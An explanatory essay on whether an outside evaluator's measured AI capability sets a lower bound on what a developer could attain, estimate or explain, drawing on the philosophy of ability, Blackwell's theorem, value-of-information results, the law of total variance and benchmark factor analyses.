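# Does an AI system's measured capability set a lower bound on what it can do, given everything its developer knows?

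## What an evaluation shows, and what the developer knows besides

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the system on them and a rule for scoring the system's performance. AI companies evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations run evaluations too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards to apply.

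An outside evaluator may be able to do little more than send a system questions and read the replies, while the developer also has the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data, in-house tools and private test results. People often treat the evaluator's result as a lower bound on the system's true capability, meaning that the system can do at least this much. It is harder than it looks to say whether the result is still a lower bound given everything the developer knows, partly because "capability" and "lower bound" each have more than one meaning.

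### From task to score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers test an existing model for dangerous abilities. They identify ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to complete the proxies. If it succeeds, they hold back the release or take some other precaution; otherwise, they tend to assume that the model is safe to deploy.

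OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of the hands-on laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI wrote them with the firm Gryphon Scientific and never published them, so they should not have been in the model's training data. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%. This is below OpenAI's comparison score of 80%, which is the result of taking the most common expert answer to each question. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra refused or only partly answered many of the questions. If all of those replies are counted as correct, its score rises to 54 out of 60, or 90.00%, well above the comparison score.

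Those two figures are for the same model and differ only in the scoring rule. The lower figure counts answers the model gave, while the higher one also credits it with sixteen it did not give. OpenAI offers the higher figure as a cautious upper bound on performance. That bound applies only to this test as it was run. With more time or better tools, the model might have got the remaining six questions right too.

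How an evaluator runs a system matters as much as how they score the results. The evaluator words the prompt, decides how long the model may reason, and often adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. How much elicitation an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes an agent's average performance from the most it can achieve. Measuring the average takes a large sample of tasks, but a few tasks may reveal the most an agent can achieve if a person removes obstacles such as a CAPTCHA or a failed server.

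### What it is for a model to be able to do something

A score records what a system did on one occasion, while a capability is what the system would succeed at under stated means, budget and conditions, whether or not anyone has shown it. People often confuse the two. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, criticizes the practice of treating evaluation scores as measurements of capability without defining the term.

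In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to specify what having a capability means. They begin with Kevin, who might be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. We can test him by showing him vases and checking his verdicts. The background conditions of the test include the light in the room, how much time he gets, and whether he may pick the vases up. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, the settings for choosing each next word, and the scaffold.

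Kevin's record can mislead in both directions. He may be able to spot forgeries but fail because the light is bad. He may lack the skill and be right about one vase by luck. Or he may be right about all of them because he has seen these vases before and remembers the labels, which shows a good memory rather than any skill at spotting forgeries. Harding and Sharadin define ability in a way that deals with each of these cases. They count a model as able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when it "tries" to do X.

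"Trying" here implies nothing about a mind. A model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. The authors propose testing this by varying the question. If the model is trying to do X, its output should change when a detail that matters to X changes, and otherwise stay the same. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" appears to be adding. But if the prompt began by telling it to answer 57 to every question, it will still answer 57 when 23 is replaced with 24, and it will no longer appear to be adding.

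Harding and Sharadin would have an evaluator discard the outputs where the model did not try, which gives another score for the 60 laboratory questions. Discarding the sixteen refusals and partial answers leaves 38 right answers out of 44, or 86%, which is above OpenAI's mark. This score is imperfect because the questions a model refuses may well differ from the ones it answers. Luck also affects it. A blind guess among four options is three times as likely to be wrong as right, so if all six wrong answers were guesses, about two of the right ones probably were too.

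Harding and Sharadin concede that their account fits awkwardly with a model that safety training has changed so thoroughly that no prompt would get it to try a harmful task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible repair, which is to require that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success. Further training raises a related difficulty. They regard a model that someone has trained further as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. But a developer deciding whether stolen weights would be dangerous will want to count what a thief could train the model to do. Both positions are reasonable, so anyone making a claim about a model's capability has to state which means they are allowing, such as further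 training.

### A floor and no ceiling

Because the definition requires reliable success only under some set of conditions, an evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one such set. Showing that the model lacks the ability is harder, since the evaluator would have to rule out every set, including prompts and scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that when a system completes a task, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much". They argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out the best a model can do. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a security test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on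 the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

The view that tests set only a lower bound on capability is now widely accepted. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace and adds that an evaluator's ability to tell answers apart also limits what a test can certify. OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because other prompts, further training, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more.

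Most of the argument in this literature is about the lack of an upper bound on capability, and the lower bound gets much less scrutiny. The lower bound rests on the inference that if a system did something, it can do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that inference is valid. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) discusses Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The example raises the question of whether she was able to hit the bullseye on an occasion when she tried and succeeded.

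Many philosophers say no, because ability requires control and Susie has almost none. They can point to a case from Anthony Kenny, in which Alice will draw a card blind from a shuffled pack. She is certain to draw a red card or a black one, but it sounds false that she can draw a red card, and equally false that she can draw a black one. Mandelkern defends the inference by asking how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock. The natural answer is 0.1%, exactly the chance that she will hit it, but if ability required control the answer ought to be zero. Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, thinks the inference has counterexamples but accepts a past-tense version, roughly that whoever did a thing was able to do it.

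The dispute matters less for AI testing than one might fear, because an evaluation always reports what a system has already done. A more important point, which Mandelkern expects everyone to grant, is that doing something once does not show a general ability to do it. Susie may have been able to hit the bullseye on that throw, but she is not able to hit bullseyes in general. Similarly, one solved task shows that a system could solve that task under those conditions, but it takes repeated success on varied tasks to show that it can solve tasks of that kind. The weaker claim is sometimes enough, since a single successful break-in to a power grid is alarming whatever the system's average success rate.

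Barnett and Thiergart themselves attach a condition to the stronger claim. A system that gets 60% on a standard set of security questions will probably get about 60% on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. They stress that performance outside may be much higher. It may also be lower, and then the 60% was never a floor under real-world ability in the first place. (Leaked answers and faulty marking can also push a score too high.)

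### What the developer has in addition

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort what a developer can share with outsiders, from the bare minimum to nearly everything. They find that outside evaluators usually work near the minimum. The table uses their categories.

| | Outside evaluator, typically | Developer, in addition |
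|---|---|---|
| Model | Sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Weights and internal states; earlier versions; versions without safety training; freedom to train further |
| Training data | At most a list of broad topics | The data itself and records of how staff chose and filtered it |
| Deployment | The standing instructions and a list of tools | The design of the scaffold and the settings for each run |
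| Test results | Its own, and perhaps a bare assurance about the developer's | Full internal reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of measures | The filters, their thresholds and their error rates |
| Time | Often days rather than weeks | The whole period of development |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would also include what the developer's staff know and could say in an interview. Evaluators' access varies a good deal. Four large companies gave the evaluator METR non-public information for one of its reports, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

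The developer may not have everything in the middle column, although the heading "in addition" suggests that it does. An evaluator may keep its test questions secret, or employ experts and graders whom the developer lacks. The "evaluator's variables" are everything the evaluator observed or used, and the "developer's information" is everything the developer holds about the system. If the developer's information includes all of the evaluator's variables, the information is "nested", and the case for treating the evaluator's result as a lower bound is strongest.

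### Three quantities to bound

A lower bound has to be a lower bound on something, and the developer's extra information bears on three different quantities.

On one reading, what a system can do is the best result its developer could obtain from it. The evaluator's result is then a lower bound, provided that the developer knows everything the evaluator knows and can repeat the evaluator's run, and that the score is sound. For example, the Astra system card reports a test that asks for predictions of how readily certain viruses enter cells. The standard model scored 0.42, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, scored 0.45. An evaluator with access only to the standard model would have obtained 0.42, while OpenAI could obtain 0.45. If the helpful-only version had scored lower, OpenAI would still have had the 0.42.

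If the question is instead about estimates of capability, the evaluator's result is not always a lower bound on the estimate that a fully informed developer would give, because extra information can lower an estimate as well as raise it. On another test in the same document, about the effects of changes to a protein, the standard model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. The best result is still 0.40. But if someone at OpenAI regarded the two scores as equally noisy readings of one underlying skill and had to predict the score on a fresh run, a sensible guess would be about 0.375, which is below what an evaluator with the standard model alone would have reported.

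The remaining quantity is explained variation, the share of the variation in an outcome that known variables account for. Suppose an evaluator uses the topic of each question in a test to predict which ones the model will get right. The developer knows the topics too, and also knows which of the relevant facts were in the training data. Because the developer has all the evaluator's information, the developer can explain at least as much of the variation, provided both make the best possible use of what they know. The variation the evaluator explains is therefore a lower bound on how well the developer can predict the model's results. It is not a lower bound on the results themselves, since a developer could explain nearly all the variation in the scores of a model that fails almost every task.

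## Why more methods and more information cannot lower the best attainable result

A person can try to get a high score from a model by several methods, such as a careful prompt, a scaffold, or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Each method has an expected score on a given set of tasks, which is the average it would reach over very many repetitions. The best attainable result is the highest expected score among the methods a person may use. The definition uses expected scores because the highest of many noisy runs is partly luck and tends to overstate what the same method would achieve again.

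Write s(m) for the expected score of method m, and call the evaluator's set of methods E and the developer's set D. V(E) and V(D) are the highest expected scores in the two sets. If every method in E is also in D, then V(D) cannot be lower than V(E), and the proof takes two lines:

1. Let m* be the evaluator's best method, so that s(m*) = V(E).
2. Since m* is also in D, the highest score in D is at least s(m*), so V(D) ≥ V(E).

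The proof holds even if all the developer's extra methods are useless or harmful, because the developer need not use them. Having the option to use a longer prompt or an extra tool cannot lower the best attainable result, although actually using one can make a model do worse. Mahran points out that a new prompt can suppress a distinction the model would otherwise draw.

### A worked example

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two types of task, A and B. The invented figures below are the expected scores of three methods.

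| Method | Type A | Type B | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Scaffold | 80% | 24% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 40% | 82% | 61% |

An evaluator who can only prompt the model or use the scaffold gets the best result, 52%, with the scaffold. A developer who can also fine-tune the model reaches 61%. The evaluator's 52% is a correct lower bound on the developer's best result, but underestimates it by nine percentage points.

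Suppose the developer can also tell which type each task is before choosing a method. Using the scaffold on type A and the fine-tuned model on type B gives 80% and 82%, or 81% overall, a gain of 20 points without any new method.

This gain follows from the same proof, because a rule such as "scaffold for A, fine-tuning for B" is itself a method. With three methods and two types there are nine such rules. A developer who cannot tell the types apart has only the three rules that treat every task alike. One who can has all nine, including those three. In general, if x is the unknown fact and p(x) its probability, then

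max over m of Σ p(x) s(m, x) ≤ Σ p(x) [max over m of s(m, x)].

The left side of the inequality is the best score from using the same method for every case, and the right side is the score from choosing the best method for each case. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains the inequality as a fact about tables. The sum of the largest entries in each column is at least as large as the sum of any one row.

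In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, and raises it unless the same choice is best whatever the evidence shows. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell finds a forerunner of Good's proof in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note.

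If fine-tuning had been the best method for both types, knowing the types would not have raised the score. The gain from knowing them also depends on which methods are available. An evaluator who could identify the types but had only prompting and the scaffold would score 80% on type A and 35% on type B, or 57.5% overall. Knowing the types would add 5.5 points to this evaluator's score, compared with 20 points for the developer.

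### When one source of information is always at least as useful

In practice the developer might have only a classifier that guesses each task's type. If it is right 90% of the time, following it gives an expected score of 76.1%. If someone then flips a quarter of its labels at random, accuracy falls to 70% and the expected score to 66.3%. Decision theorists call the altered labels a "garbling" of the originals. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or discarding detail, without looking at the facts again.

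The mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a source is always at least as useful as any garbling of it. He proved the converse only for the case in which the unknown fact has two possible values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that also covers sources with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the modern form set out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the theorem is that three conditions are equivalent:

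1. The second source is a garbling of the first.
2. Any strategy that a person could carry out with the second source, they could also carry out with the first.
3. Everyone who maximises expected value does at least as well with the first source, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

The first condition implies the others because a developer with the 90% labels could flip a quarter of them at random and behave exactly like someone with the 70% labels. The converse is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does so by showing that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, a person would do strictly better with the second on some decision. So no weaker condition could guarantee that the first source is at least as good for every decision.

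The simplest case is nested information, where the developer has all the information the evaluator used. The evaluator's variables are then a garbling of the developer's information, because discarding the rest would recover them. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the nested case separately and describes it as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem. When the developer and the evaluator each have relevant information that the other lacks, there may be no garbling in either direction, and in that case the guarantee does not hold.

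*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the usefulness of information depends on how much of it is relevant to the decision, not on its total quantity. A record of the author, date and length of every task could be much larger than a list of As and Bs and still not help in choosing between a scaffold and fine-tuning.

### The conditions

The bound holds if the evaluator and the developer use the same model version, tasks, scoring rule and budget, and if the developer can ignore information. In each case in the table below, one of these conditions fails, and the developer's best result is lower than the 52% the evaluator reports.

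| Condition | How it fails | Developer's best |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | Later safety training took 20 points off every score, and the developer kept no copy of the earlier version | 41% |
| Same tasks | The developer has only the evaluator's two methods, and nine in ten of its tasks are type B | 36% |
| Same scoring | The developer's marker rejects a quarter of the answers that the evaluator's marker would accept | 46% |
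| Same budget | The developer can afford only prompting | 40% |
| Freedom to ignore information | The developer has to follow the type labels, and every label is wrong | 32% |

The first three conditions ensure that s(m) means the same thing for both parties. Without them, the developer may have the evaluator's best method but get a different score from it. For example, Mahran cites evidence that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same.

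Fine-tuning complicates the first condition because a fine-tuned model can count either as a new model or as the old one used in another way. The bound holds under either definition if the evaluator and the developer use the same one. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model and reports 61%, but the developer counts only the original weights, whose best result is 52%, the bound fails.

Budget matters because obtaining information can use some of it. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves that a further measurement can be worth less than the budget it uses, although the option of making it never has negative value for someone who can decline. In the example, knowing the types is worth 20 points. If identifying them used so much of the budget that every method lost 25 points, the developer would score 56%, and it would be better to skip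 the labels and score 61%.

Being able to ignore information can help even when the information is partly right. Suppose the labels are correct 55% of the time. A developer who has to follow them scores about 59%, while one who ignores them and uses fine-tuning throughout scores 61%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same pattern for cautious decision-makers, who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected result. Free information can make them worse off if they must act on it, but not if they may ignore it.

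A developer who is free to ignore the labels may still trust them when they are wrong. Good's proof assumes that the information is true. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that the proof also assumes people are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. People have good reason to doubt this, and Neth shows that such doubts can make it rational to refuse free, relevant information. The score a developer could get should therefore be distinguished from the score it will get. A team that misreads accurate labels may score 40% on a test where 81% was attainable. The evaluator's 52% is still a lower bound on the attainable score, but not on the team's actual score.

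### Limited computation

The argument so far assumes that anyone who has a fact can use it. But everyone has limited computing power, so someone can have a fact without being able to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information by how much it improves the predictions of an observer limited to a certain family of predictive models. Much of the standard theory still holds under this definition. Adding models to the family never makes the best attainable predictions worse, and neither does adding an input, provided that the observer can ignore it, a condition the paper calls "optional ignorance".

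In ordinary information theory, processing a message cannot add information, so an encrypted message is as informative as the original if unlimited computation could recover one from the other. This standard result fails for an observer with limited computation, because decrypting the message creates information the observer can use. Suppose the evaluator and the developer both have all three methods, but the evaluator has the type labels in plain text and the developer has only an encrypted copy that it cannot decrypt. In the ordinary sense the developer has all the evaluator's information, but the evaluator reaches 81% and the developer 61%. A developer might similarly be unable to use a crucial fact buried in an enormous set of training data. The bound therefore holds only if the developer can use the evaluator's information within the budget.

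*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives a similar example. A player wins 100 points for guessing a number between 1 and 100, so a blind guess is worth one point on average. An informant will reveal the number if the player can first factor the product of two large primes. The usual calculation ignores the difficulty of factoring and values the conversation at 99 points, but if factoring is too hard, the conversation is worth about nothing. Information can also be worth more than the usual calculation suggests. Learning the first 20 digits of a safe's 40-digit binary combination reveals nothing about the secret inside, so the calculation gives it no value, but it cuts the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

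A developer could also have a valuable fact without being able to tell that it is valuable, because the value of information can be hard to compute. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines this value as the largest gain the information could bring in a decision problem with several steps. It proves that, even for a single decision-maker who forgets nothing, computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

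### When other people respond

Good's and Blackwell's results concern one person choosing in a world that does not react to what that person knows. When there are other players, information can hurt the person who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard case of two firms making the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the first makes 6 units and the second does best by making 3. The first then earns 18, while the second, which saw the other's choice, earns only 9.

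The second firm has lost 7 by learning more. Ignoring what it saw and making 4 units would earn it only 8. To avoid the loss, it would have to convince the first firm beforehand that it would ignore the information, which it cannot do credibly. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information hurts the player who gets it, and others in which it hurts both players. It exempts only games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and both hold the same beliefs.

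Knowing more could lower a developer's best result if the people who set its tests responded to what it knew. Suppose they learn that the developer can tell type A from type B, so they switch to harder tasks on which no method scores above 45%. The developer's best result is now below the evaluator's 52%. Ignoring the labels would not help, because the tasks have already changed.

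## What conditioning on more information does to estimates and to explained variation

Extra information can lower an estimate of capability even when it cannot lower the best attainable result, but it never lowers the share of variation the developer can explain. Both facts follow from the rules of conditioning, which means recomputing an estimate, or the spread around it, given the value of a known variable.

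### The law of total variance

Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance between an outcome and its mean. Let Y be the outcome on a test item, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let X be something a person knows about the item, such as its topic. The law of total variance is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

Here E[Y | X] is the average outcome among items with the same X. The first term on the right measures how far apart these group averages are, and the second is the average spread inside the groups. They add up to the total because each item's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its group's average plus that average's distance from the overall mean. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the distances above and below a group's average cancel out.

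Dividing the first term by Var(Y) gives the explained share, which is the fraction of the variation a person removes by predicting each group's average instead of the overall mean.

Suppose the developer knows X and also knows Z, such as whether the item was in the training data. Applying the law inside each group gives

Var(Y | X) = Var(E[Y | X, Z] | X) + E[Var(Y | X, Z) | X].

Neither term on the right can be negative, so dividing the groups further by Z cannot increase the average spread inside them. Var(Y) does not change, so the explained share cannot fall. That share stays the same only if Z makes no difference to the average outcome within any group.

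### The estimate can fall as the explained share rises

Suppose a system passes 60% of the items on a test, and the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes one item from another. If p is the pass rate, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the evaluator can explain none of this variance.

The developer knows which half of the items were in the training data. The system passed 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Both pass rates differ from the overall rate of 0.6 by 0.3, so the variance between the groups is 0.3², or 0.09. Knowing which items were in the training data therefore explains 0.09 of the total variance of 0.24, or 37.5%. The remaining 0.15 is the average of the variances within the two groups, 0.09 and 0.21.

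The evaluator estimates that the system will score 60% on new items. The developer explains more of the variation and estimates 30%.

The evaluator's 60% would be the right prediction for more items from the same mixture, half of them already familiar to the system. It is wrong as a prediction for items that are all new. The developer's 30% has a limit too, since it applies to items like the unfamiliar half of the test. If those happened to be harder than the others, part of the gap between 90% and 30% comes from difficulty, and the developer would have to allow for that. (How often training data really does contain test items is a matter for a later section.)

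Suppose the developer also knows the topic of each item. Each half of the test is split evenly between biology and chemistry. The system passes 90% of the familiar items on either topic, but 50% of the unfamiliar biology items and 10% of the unfamiliar chemistry items.

| What the person knows | Estimate for an item | Average variance left | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 60% | 0.24 | 0% |
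| Also whether the item was in the training data | 90% or 30% | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Also the topic | 90%, 50% or 10% | 0.13 | 45.8% |

Learning the topic raises the explained share again and moves the estimate for unfamiliar items up in biology and down in chemistry. It can also leave the developer less certain about a particular item, because the law guarantees less variance only on average. For an unfamiliar biology item, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 the evaluator started with.

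The estimates agree with each other on average as well. Half the items have an estimate of 90% and half have 30%, which averages to the evaluator's 60%. In general,

E[ E[Y | X, Z] | X ] = E[Y | X].

If we average the better-informed estimate over all the cases that the less-informed person cannot tell apart, we get the less-informed estimate. The equation assumes that both people start from the same probabilities and use them correctly.

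The evaluator's estimate is therefore not, in general, a lower bound on the developer's. If the developer's estimate were sometimes higher and never lower, its average would also be higher, which contradicts the equation. The evaluator's estimate is a guaranteed lower bound only when the developer's extra information never changes the estimate.

It also follows that an evaluator should not expect the developer's estimate to be higher or lower than their own on average. Suppose a system scores 60% on a test, and the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that test items leaked into the training data. The system would pass 30% of new items if there was a leak and 60% if there wasn't. The evaluator should already predict 50% for new items, because predicting 60% would ignore the possible leak. The developer, who knows whether the items leaked, will predict either 30% or 60%.

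### What the output adds to what the developer already knows

So far the question has been how much a person can explain after adding the developer's information to the evaluator's. Another question is how much the system's output explains beyond what the developer already knows. The answers can be very different, which is easiest to see when information is measured in bits.

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(T; O) between a fact T and an output O is the number of bits by which seeing O reduces a person's uncertainty about T, on average. If K is what the developer knows, then

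I(T; K, O) = I(T; K) + I(T; O | K).

The left side is the information K and O together provide about T. The last term is the information the output adds beyond K. Since this term cannot be negative, adding a source never reduces the total. *Partial Information Decomposition of Electronic Observables Along a Reaction Coordinate* (2026), a chemistry paper, derives the same result from the fact that conditioning reduces uncertainty on average.

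The last term can still be larger or smaller than I(T; O), the information in the output alone. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) shows this with two simple cases. In an AI version of these cases, T is whether a compound is toxic, with each answer equally likely.

In the copying case, the system repeats an answer that the developer put in its instructions. Reading the output gives an outsider one bit of information and the developer none.

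In the exclusive-or case, the developer has set the system to reverse its correct answers if a secret coin toss came up heads. An outsider who reads "toxic" learns nothing, because the answer is as likely to be reversed as not. The coin toss alone reveals nothing about the compound either. But the developer, who knows the toss, can work out the right answer from the output. (The name comes from logic. The output is "toxic" if exactly one of two things is true: the compound is toxic, or the coin came up heads.)

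| Bits about the compound | Copying | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| From the output alone | 1 | 0 |
| From the developer's information alone | 1 | 0 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| From the output, beyond the developer's information | 0 | 1 |

Conditioning on the developer's information reduces the output's contribution from one bit to zero in the copying case and raises it from zero to one bit in the other case. The explained share of variance likewise falls from 100% to 0% in the copying case and rises from 0% to 100% in the other.

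In more ordinary cases too, extra information can increase or decrease how much a result adds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has some skill, and that it passes a task only if it has the skill and a tool happens to work, which also has a 50% chance. The result of the task then carries 0.31 bits about the skill. If the developer already has a log showing whether the tool worked, the result adds 0.50 bits about the skill, because a failure with a working tool proves that the skill is missing. If the developer instead has the result of another task, which needs the same skill and a separate tool, the new result adds only 0.24 bits. *Synergy and Redundancy Dominated Effects in Time Series via Transfer Entropy Decompositions* (2022) proves that the result always adds the most given the log and the least given the other task's result, unless the chance of having the skill is 0 or 1.

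Subtracting I(T; O) from I(T; O | K) gives the interaction information, which is −1 in the copying case and +1 in the exclusive-or case. Many people found the negative values puzzling. Williams and Beer explain that the quantity is synergy minus redundancy, where synergy is information available only from the two sources together and redundancy is information available from either one. The two can cancel out. If a system copies one answer and uses a secret coin toss to decide whether to reverse another, its output carries one bit on its own and adds one bit to the developer's information, so the difference is zero. The first bit is about the copied answer, and the second is about the other answer.

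The amount of information an evaluator finds in a system's outputs is a lower bound on the information in those outputs combined with what the developer already knows, but it does not show how much the developer would learn from the outputs.

### Why a model with more variables can predict worse

The law of total variance is about the true group averages in the whole population of items. In practice, people estimate those averages from limited data, and every extra variable leaves less data for each estimate.

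Suppose a system has a 60% chance of passing any item, and someone uses irrelevant file names to sort the results of 100 items into 25 groups of four. On those 100 items, predicting each group's own average instead of the overall average cuts the expected squared error from about 0.24 to 0.18. The file names therefore seem to explain about a quarter of the variation, although they actually explain none. On new items, the same predictions raise the error from about 0.24 to 0.30, because an average of only four results is usually some way off. The developer can ignore the file names, but first has to find out that they are irrelevant.

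Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mild case of this in real scores. Zhu used a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which 96 configurations (models with a particular reasoning setting) had scores for all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or jobs with many steps. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks and checked the predictions on configurations left out of the fitting.

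With three factors (hidden variables estimated from how scores rise and fall together), the predictions explained 80.8% of the variation. Zhu then added more facts about each model. The typical error fell from 0.410 to 0.391 standard deviations on the data used for fitting, but rose from 0.433 to 0.438 on the data left out. The extra facts clearly did not help, though the rise is too small to show that they did harm.

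Adding variables did help at an earlier step. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation, less than the three factors did. The three factors did better than the average with fitting methods that use weighted sums, but worse with methods that use decision trees.

Predictions can be most accurate with very few variables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and tried to recover them by describing each model with a few numbers. The error was lowest with two numbers and rose with more. Their final method, which uses two, had a median error of 4.6 points.

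*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of summarising the scores of 4,395 open models on 18 sets of reasoning tasks to predict their scores on a nineteenth. The first uses principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores, with weights chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second uses a factor model that allows for model size and attributes part of each score to the quirks of the test. The factor model leaves more of the variation unexplained by design, because those quirks do not carry over to other tests.

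Kearns fitted the predictions on the lower-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the rest. The factor model did better on 12 of the 19 task sets, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. This is weak evidence because the difference was not statistically significant and about 70% of it came from one task set.

### Why a high explained share is not a high capability

Suppose the developer in the earlier example improves the system until it passes 95% of the familiar items and 85% of the unfamiliar ones. The overall score is now 90%, so the variance is 0.09. The variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. Knowing the training data now explains 2.8% of the variance, down from 37.5%, while the pass rate on unfamiliar items has risen from 30% to 85%.

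The share of variation explained can also change when the system stays the same. If only one item in ten had been in the training data, with pass rates of 90% and 30% as before, the developer would explain 14% of the variation. The share therefore depends on the test items as well as the system, and may be very different on another test.

Similarly, if every leading model could help to design a pathogen equally well, or if none could help at all, that ability would account for none of the differences between them. The ADeLe Team makes this point against methods that identify capabilities from the variation between models. The team has its own method to promote, but the point follows from the definition of variance.

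Krakauer (2026) reports a possible case in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. On four benchmarks, the first principal component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, after models that reason at length before answering had arrived. The best scores kept rising over these years. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional.

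### How much variation capability models explain

Several other studies measure how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single number can explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to a large set of models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) studies agents, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) studies cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind Epoch's capability index.

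| Study | Models and tests | Explained by one variable | Explained by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 models, 4 to 13 benchmarks | 78.2% to 90.4% | 91.2% to 97.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 18 task sets at a time | at least 73% | |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | |
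| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models with one scaffold, 54 benchmarks | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95.25% | |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| Epoch AI | Data behind its index | about half | |

The range for Zeng and Papailiopoulos comes from parts of their table with no missing scores. These parts are small, from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen.

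In most of these studies, one number accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the variation. This fits another Epoch AI finding, that benchmarks from different categories are correlated nearly as closely (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). But the share depends heavily on the sample. In Zhu's data, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and this rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

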